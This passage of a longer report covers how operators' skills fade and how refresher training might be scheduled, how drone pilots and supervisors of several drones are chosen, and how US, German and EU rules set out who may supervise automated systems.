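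The researchers tested people soon after the practice, so the advantage may fade. Other researchers have waited longer. For *The interaction of drill and practice and error training with individual differences*, Kluge, Ritzmann and colleagues trained 38 people for five hours on a simulated process, either by drill or by a method built around errors, and gave them a 70-minute transfer test nine weeks later. They also measured the trainees' general mental ability and conscientiousness, because one method may not suit everybody.

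### How fast skills fade

The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that trainees can do well on the last day of a course and still fail a few months later. What they lose depends on the kind of skill.

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers switched off more and more of the automation until the pilots had only raw instrument readings and manual controls. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that even pilots who said they seldom practised were still good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand.

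They had more trouble with the thinking. Without a map display, for example, some lost track of where the aircraft was. Casner told Inside Science that pilots had to build a picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". Research from the 1970s had found much the same after breaks from flying. Well-learned control skills lasted, but within a few months pilots got significantly worse at recalling procedures, making calculations and keeping track of their position.

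Bainbridge worried about both manual and thinking skills, and Casner's results suggest that thinking skills deserve more of the training time. The results also suggest that operators can practise these skills during ordinary work. The researchers concluded that pilots' thinking skills may depend on how actively they stay engaged while the automation flies. A pilot who works out where the aircraft should be before she looks at the map gets some practice on every flight.

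However, the researchers tested the pilots at only one point in their careers, so they couldn't measure how much skill each had lost. Some may never have been good at navigating without a map. The colonoscopy study, despite its other problems, had earlier measurements for comparison.

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined the results of many experiments and found that people lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. People also lost less skill when the test conditions resembled the training conditions. A plant that retests operators in the same simulator with the same fault may therefore overestimate how well they would handle a real fault.

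People can quickly regain skills they have lost through lack of practice. In *Retention of Multiple-Task Performance*, young and older adults learned to do several tasks at once, then went five months without practice. The older adults lost more skill, but both groups returned to their trained level after four five-minute trials.

Those 20 minutes matter a great deal to an operator. If she regains her skill after four attempts in a simulator, she needs only a short refresher, but her ability to relearn is little use if her first attempt is on the real plant. Scores averaged over a refresher session hide how she performs on the first attempt because they mix it with later ones. Researchers who retested 150 people after a month likewise found that the choice of measure can distort estimates of skill decay, especially when people relearn.

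There is less research on refreshers in process plants. Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting skill decay*, noted that nobody had studied skill decay in process automation systematically, and compared four kinds of refresher on a simulated process. The review *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) covers several dangerous industries. Even minor refreshers have an effect, according to Ruhr University Bochum's summary (2022). During initial training, giving feedback and directing trainees' attention to the relevant readings help. People with more ability, motivation and experience are more likely to retain a skill.

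None of this gives a plant a schedule, but a rough calculation can help. Suppose an operator has a 90% chance of handling a fault just after a refresher, and this chance falls by 8% of its value each month. If each refresher fully restores her skill and a failure is equally likely at any time, her average chance of handling it is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.92ᵀ) / (0.0834 × T)

where T is the number of months between refreshers. The result is 57% with a refresher every year, 80% with one every three months and 86% with one every month. With these numbers, moving from yearly to quarterly refreshers helps much more than moving from quarterly to monthly. The real rate of loss will differ from plant to plant, and first-attempt scores are the way to find it.

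### A year's training for one operator

If an operator of the chemical vessel sees a controller failure once every two years on average, and there are four equally common kinds, there is a 37% chance that she won't have seen a given kind after eight years. The plant also has an aid that sounds alarms and suggests causes.

Her training for the year could look like this:

| Training | Time | Main evidence | People tested |
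|---|---|---|---|
| Trace how controls, sensors and pipes connect, and predict the effect of each fault | 3 hours in January | Kieras and Bovair; Kieras | Students and others recruited on campus, with a simulated panel |
| Practise the standard procedures | 3 hours in January | Morris | Participants in a plant simulation |
| Handle varied, unannounced faults | One hour a month from February | Landman and colleagues | Airline pilots in a simulator |
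| Face both missed faults and wrong diagnoses | During the monthly sessions | Bahner and colleagues | Participants in a process simulation |
| Predict the valve's position before looking at it | Two minutes a week | Casner and colleagues | Airline pilots in a simulator |
| Do the first run of each session without a warm-up, and score it separately | During the monthly sessions | *Retention of Multiple-Task Performance* | Young and older adults on an artificial work task |

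This adds up to between 18 and 19 hours, or about 1% of a working year. The monthly interval is a judgement, because none of these experiments established the best interval. Quarterly sessions would probably keep most of the benefit if she only had to retain her skills, but she also needs enough sessions to encounter a variety of faults.

A monthly session might have four runs of 15 minutes. In the first, the cooling pipe clogs while she is filling in a report, and no alarm sounds. She has to notice that the valve is opening too far. In the second, the temperature rises briefly and the controller corrects it, so she should wait. In the third, the valve sticks and the temperature rises, but the aid wrongly reports a drifting thermometer. A second thermometer confirms the rise. The fourth is an ordinary batch. The next month, the instructor changes the order, the recipe and the faults.

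If two runs in each session need an intervention, the operator will handle 22 failures in 11 sessions, as many as she would see in 44 years at work. The aid might diagnose eight of them correctly, miss seven and misdiagnose the other seven. Including misdiagnoses as well as misses should keep her from concluding that the aid is always right when it does give a diagnosis.

But this also makes the aid look much worse than it is. The instructor should tell her its real error rate and penalise unnecessary interventions as well as missed faults. Otherwise she may learn to reject good advice, or to stop batches that would have been fine.

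After each run, she should explain what she thought was happening and what she expected next. The instructor can then tell whether she understood the fault or found the right action by luck. The instructor can also catch the error that the diagram group made with the phasers, when their reasoning led them to give up on something that still worked.

The plant couldn't easily tell from real failures whether the training had worked. With 20 operators, it would see about ten failures a year. If the training raised the share that operators handle well from 60% to 90%, the plant would need about 32 failures with trained operators and 32 with untrained ones to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large improvement. Collecting that many would take more than six years.

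The plant could get an answer much sooner by using a simulator. It could train ten operators with the new programme and ten with the old one, wait three months after their last session, and then give each operator four faults that neither group had practised. This would give 40 first attempts per group, although the plant would need somewhat more if a few operators made most of the mistakes.

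## Choosing who supervises: drone crews, reactor operators and legal rules

Instructors have less to teach if trainees arrive with some of the skills they need. At first, the US Air Force staffed the Predator, a surveillance drone that later carried missiles, with pilots from crewed combat aircraft. Triplett (2008), in *The Effects of Commercial Video Game Playing*, cites a calculation that 3% of fighter pilots were filling 45% of the posts in Predator squadrons. Fighter pilots were in short supply, so the Air Force had good reason to ask who else could do the job.

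### What flying experience adds

Schreiber and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in 2002 with a Predator simulator. Participants were new to the drone but differed in flying experience. They practised basic manoeuvres and landings until they reached a set standard, then flew a reconnaissance task. According to *Human Factors of UAVs*, a review of research on drones in civilian airspace, people with flying experience generally needed fewer practice trials and did better at reconnaissance.

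The benefit of flight experience seems to level off early. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) describes an Air Force Research Laboratory study, apparently the same one, in which 150 to 200 flight hours were enough for most pilots to learn the Predator's basic manoeuvres and landings. More experienced pilots did not do significantly better on the simulated tasks. The study may have missed a small advantage, but it gives little reason to think that flight hours beyond the first 200 add much to this skill.

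The type of controls on the drone also matters. A Predator pilot uses a stick and rudder, much as in a crewed aircraft. The operator of the Army's Hunter drone turned knobs to choose flight settings, and the automation did the steering. When Barnes and colleagues (2000) asked Hunter operators which skills their job required, they gave little weight to flying skills other than communication. The researchers concluded there was little point in choosing qualified pilots.

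*Human Factors of UAVs* suggests that the different controls may explain why the two studies disagree. Their methods differed too. Schreiber's team measured performance, while Barnes's team collected opinions, and an operator who has never been a pilot can't easily judge what flying experience would add.

Some habits from flying in a cockpit can hinder drone pilots. A pilot in a cockpit feels the aircraft move and sees the ground in her peripheral vision, but a drone pilot has neither cue. Aviation Today mentions evidence that experienced pilots may need to unlearn their dependence on both, especially for landing.

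### Pilots against video-game players

McKinley, McIntire and Funke (2011) compared drone pilots with people who played video games and people who didn't. The tests covered skills such as memory, timing and spatial awareness, and included a simulated Predator landing. Torrence, Nelson and colleagues (2021) summarise the results in *Annotated Bibliography (1990–2019)*, a research review for the FAA.

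Pilots and gamers both outperformed non-gamers on every task. The gamers did nearly as well as the pilots on most tasks, but were worse at following the descent path to the runway. They did better than the pilots on Warship Commander, a simulated naval air-defence task in which the player handles many aircraft at once.

These pilots already flew drones, so the experiment can't show how much of their skill came from crewed aircraft. The gamers' skill may not have come from gaming either, because people with quick reactions may be drawn to games and also be good at flying drones. The list of skills came from Triplett's interviews with nine people, which were meant to find overlap between gaming and flying the Predator. The list left out skills in which gamers would probably do badly, such as talking to air traffic control.

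In *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*, Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) studied the decision to intervene. Sixty people, including professional pilots, private pilots and gamers, each made 21 decisions during a simulated cargo flight, choosing each time whether to leave the automation in control or take over manually.

Torrence and colleagues report that professional pilots and gamers were more confident than the control group. But confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, and the relationship was weakest in the most dangerous situations. An interviewer may therefore learn little from a candidate's confidence about how well that person will decide in an emergency.

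### How the Air Force changed its recruitment

In September 2008 General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, announced two responses to the shortage of drone pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs*. The Air Force would send 100 new graduates of pilot training straight to drones each year, and it would try out officers who had never trained as pilots in the same job. In 2009 it created a separate career for drone pilots, with a training course for officers who had never flown.

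The Air Force chose 20 captains for the trial from more than 70 volunteers. Eight passed the initial screening in light aircraft, apparently out of a first group of ten. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this was the same as the usual pass rate for conventional pilot candidates. The result was encouraging, but eight out of ten is consistent with a true pass rate from about 44% to 97%. The captains had also come through a competitive selection, so they may have been more capable than later recruits.

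Evidence on how non-pilots do in drone training is mixed. According to Torrence and colleagues' summary of a 2016 book chapter by Bennett and colleagues, the military opened the job to non-pilots after research found that they did about as well in training as student pilots and traditional pilots. But Shephard Media's *Manned flight critical to RPA pilots, USAF finds* (2014) reports a comparison by an Air Force squadron in which students from the drone course needed more check rides, or flight tests, than those from traditional pilot training. An officer involved called a private pilot's licence "a necessary foundation".

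A student who needs extra tests may still become a good drone pilot. Barron, Carretta and Rose (2016) tracked supervisors' ratings of drone pilots in the pilots' first three years. In the first year, pilots with more aviation knowledge and faster visual perception were rated higher. Over the full three years, no aptitude test predicted the ratings, but conscientious and emotionally stable pilots were rated higher. The sample of drone pilots was fairly small, though, and a supervisor may rate a conscientious pilot highly without knowing how that pilot would handle a failure.

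None of these studies compares accidents per flight hour for former cockpit pilots and drone-only pilots on similar missions, which would be a better test of the policy. Aviation Today reports an Air Force finding that experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgement as enlisted operators without military flight training. This suggests that cockpit experience doesn't guarantee good judgement, but the two groups may have flown different drones and missions.

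The Army used enlisted soldiers with no pilot training to operate its drones. They needed a minimum score on an aptitude test, ten weeks of basic training and at least 25 weeks of advanced training.

### From flying one drone to supervising several

The best recruit for flying one drone may not be the best for supervising six. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, describe the Pentagon's plan for one person to manage several vehicles and missions, with automation doing most of the work that two or three people now do for one vehicle. That changes how much manual flying skill, knowledge of airspace and the ability to divide attention matter.

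Manual flying skill matters most when a person lands the drone or flies it by hand after a failure, and it matters less as automation takes over the steering. Torrence and colleagues describe a comparison of job requirements in which limb coordination was the only ability that experts rated as more important for pilots of crewed aircraft than for drone pilots.

Drone supervisors have to understand air traffic controllers' instructions, other traffic, weather and the rules of the air, however many drones they supervise. The same comparison found that drones and crewed aircraft require similar knowledge. Pilots already have this knowledge, but others can learn much of it in a classroom and show it in a written examination.

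Dividing attention becomes much more important. Suppose a drone can safely fly for 100 seconds without attention and each check takes 20 seconds. While one drone flies unattended, the operator can check 100 / 20 = 5 others, so she can supervise six. If one develops a fault that takes her three minutes to fix, the other five all go unattended for too long. Skill at manual flying might shorten the repair, but she also has to decide whether to give up on the faulty drone to protect the rest.

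*Human Factors of UAVs* reports that one person had successfully controlled several drones only when the drones' activities were closely coordinated, nothing in the environment disturbed them and the automation was highly reliable. When one drone failed, the operator's ability to monitor the others fell sharply.

*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) shows how poor judgement can waste extra machines. Sixteen people supervised two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a building. They had eight minutes, and their score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

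Scores were highest with four to six robots. People with eight could have left two outside and scored about as well as with six, but only three of the 16 did anything like this. The others tended to send in too many and then couldn't get them all out in time. They needed to know how many robots they could handle. Better steering would not have helped, because the robots found their own way through the building.

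The researchers also tried software that worked out which robot needed attention next. They concluded that such software should guide operators rather than dictate to them, because small changes in the situation could make its predictions wrong.

Gaming may help people divide their attention. In a 2015 experiment by Lin and colleagues, people who reported more gaming experience were more accurate and neglected fewer tasks while supervising several simulated drones. They also relied more on the automation, which helps only if the automation is reliable. *Gaming experience predicts UAS operator performance and workload* (Ferraro, Mouloua and colleagues, 2022) also found that gaming experience predicted performance in simulated search and rescue missions.

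Practice with drones may not always help. Cuevas and colleagues (2015) put 18 aviation students into two-person crews for a simulated port patrol. Flight experience was associated with better crew coordination, and shooting-game experience with better spatial orientation. But students with more simulated drone experience managed their tasks worse, possibly because they had practised without feedback. With only nine crews and several comparisons, any of these results could be due to chance.

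For a job supervising several drones, it therefore makes sense to test how well candidates divide their attention, teach them the airspace rules, and keep someone with recent manual flying practice available for landings and failures.

### Three ways the law matches people to tasks

A regulator can't interview every candidate, so it has to decide what an employer must check. Part 53, the newest of the three rules compared here, is the US nuclear regulator's optional licensing framework for new reactors. It took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

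Part 53 sets different rules for operators depending on how much the plant's safety relies on them. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" is designed to meet the safety criteria without relying on anyone to limit the effects of an accident, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*. Such a plant can use generally licensed operators, who don't need individual licences from the NRC. Under the definition in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, these operators may work the controls that directly affect the reactor's power.

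These operators still have to train and pass examinations, and section 53.815 (eCFR, *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*) makes the company that runs the plant responsible for both. For individually licensed operators, section 53.780 (eCFR, *Training, examination, and proficiency program*) requires initial training based on a "systems approach", which starts by analysing what the job involves. The NRC must approve this training before the company uses it, and the examination must test a representative sample of the knowledge, skills and abilities the job needs.

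The evidence supports testing candidates on the job's actual tasks more than counting their years of service. But a test can reward a wrong mental model if the examiners share it. Before Three Mile Island, trainees failed their certification exam if they let the emergency pumps fill the system, although leaving those pumps running would have saved the core in the accident.

The case for general licences rests on the plant's design, not on evidence that these operators perform as well as individually licensed ones. It therefore depends on the quality of the safety analysis, which before Three Mile Island had not properly covered the kind of leak that occurred there. A plant designed to stay safe without human help must also withstand mistaken actions by its operators, such as cutting back the emergency pumps.

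Germany puts more weight on formal qualifications. Its Road Traffic Act requires driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor, who can deactivate a vehicle and approve manoeuvres that need permission. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. The AFGBV, an ordinance in force since July 2022, set out the qualifications for the job: an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a relevant field, training from the manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle and a record that shows reliability.

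The evidence best supports the manufacturer's training. In Kieras's phaser experiment, this kind of knowledge about a particular machine helped more than knowledge of the underlying physics. An engineer may understand a fault message more quickly, but a degree doesn't show that she can judge within seconds whether it is safe to drive around a parked lorry. The driving licence is closer to that task, though it raises the same doubts as in the dispute over Waymo's agents. Recorded traffic scenes with known answers would test the skill directly.

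The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of work and leaves the choice of supervisors largely to employers. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. It doesn't require a set number of years of experience, a degree or an examination.

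Article 14 requires the system's maker to design it so that these people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check adds less if both people are likely to make the same mistake, as with two remote agents who watch the same video.

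The trial of physicians trained in AI literacy suggested that knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. An employer could show a supervisor's competence more convincingly by planting errors in realistic cases and measuring how many she catches. She also needs the authority to act on the errors she spots, or she can't prevent harm.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

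| Rule | What the supervisor needs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 53, generally licensed operators | Training, examination and continued proficiency | In force since April 2026; optional framework |
| German technical supervisor | Technical qualification, manufacturer's training, driving licence, reliability | In force since July 2022 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training and authority, with no fixed test | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

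### Which experience for which task

An employer filling a supervisory job can start by breaking it into tasks. The table below gives the experience that the evidence favours for each task. The evidence is stronger where researchers directly measured the performance of working professionals, and weaker where they relied on students, simulations or opinions.

| Task | Experience to look for | Main evidence | Strength |
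|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Has controlled the process by hand and dealt with faults that the machine missed | Kessel and Wickens; Bahner and colleagues | Moderate: controlled experiments, but on simulated systems |
| Diagnosing alarms | Knows how this system's controls and parts connect, and has practised on varied faults | Kieras; Landman and colleagues | Mixed: Morris found that teaching principles didn't improve diagnosis |
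| Answering a machine's question | Can judge the same kind of case accurately without the machine | Dratsch and colleagues; Dissanayake and colleagues | Fairly strong for doctors, limited for programmers and indirect for robotaxi agents |
| Taking over | Has recent practice with similar controls, including unexpected failures | Schreiber and colleagues; Landman and colleagues | Moderate for how to take over, weak for when |

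The evidence on when to take over is weak because it comes mainly from the few experienced people in the tunnel experiment. Someone who has learned to give a slow robot time to recover may need to unlearn that habit before supervising a fast vehicle.

Years of service can help an employer decide whom to test, though they don't appear in the table. A radiologist with ten years' experience is more likely than a beginner to notice the AI's mistakes, and testing her on a few dozen cases with known answers would show whether she does. A test of monitoring has to last long enough for her to get bored and include other work that competes for her attention.

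Few candidates will be good at all four tasks, so an employer might divide the tasks among several people. Tvaryanas (2006), as summarised by Torrence and colleagues, saw advantages in letting drone crews specialise and pass control to one another. But the person taking over may not know what has just happened. *Human Factors of UAVs* reports that a number of military drones crashed or had other accidents during handovers between crews, generally because the receiving crew's station wasn't set up correctly. An employer that divides the job should test the handover as carefully as it tests the candidates.
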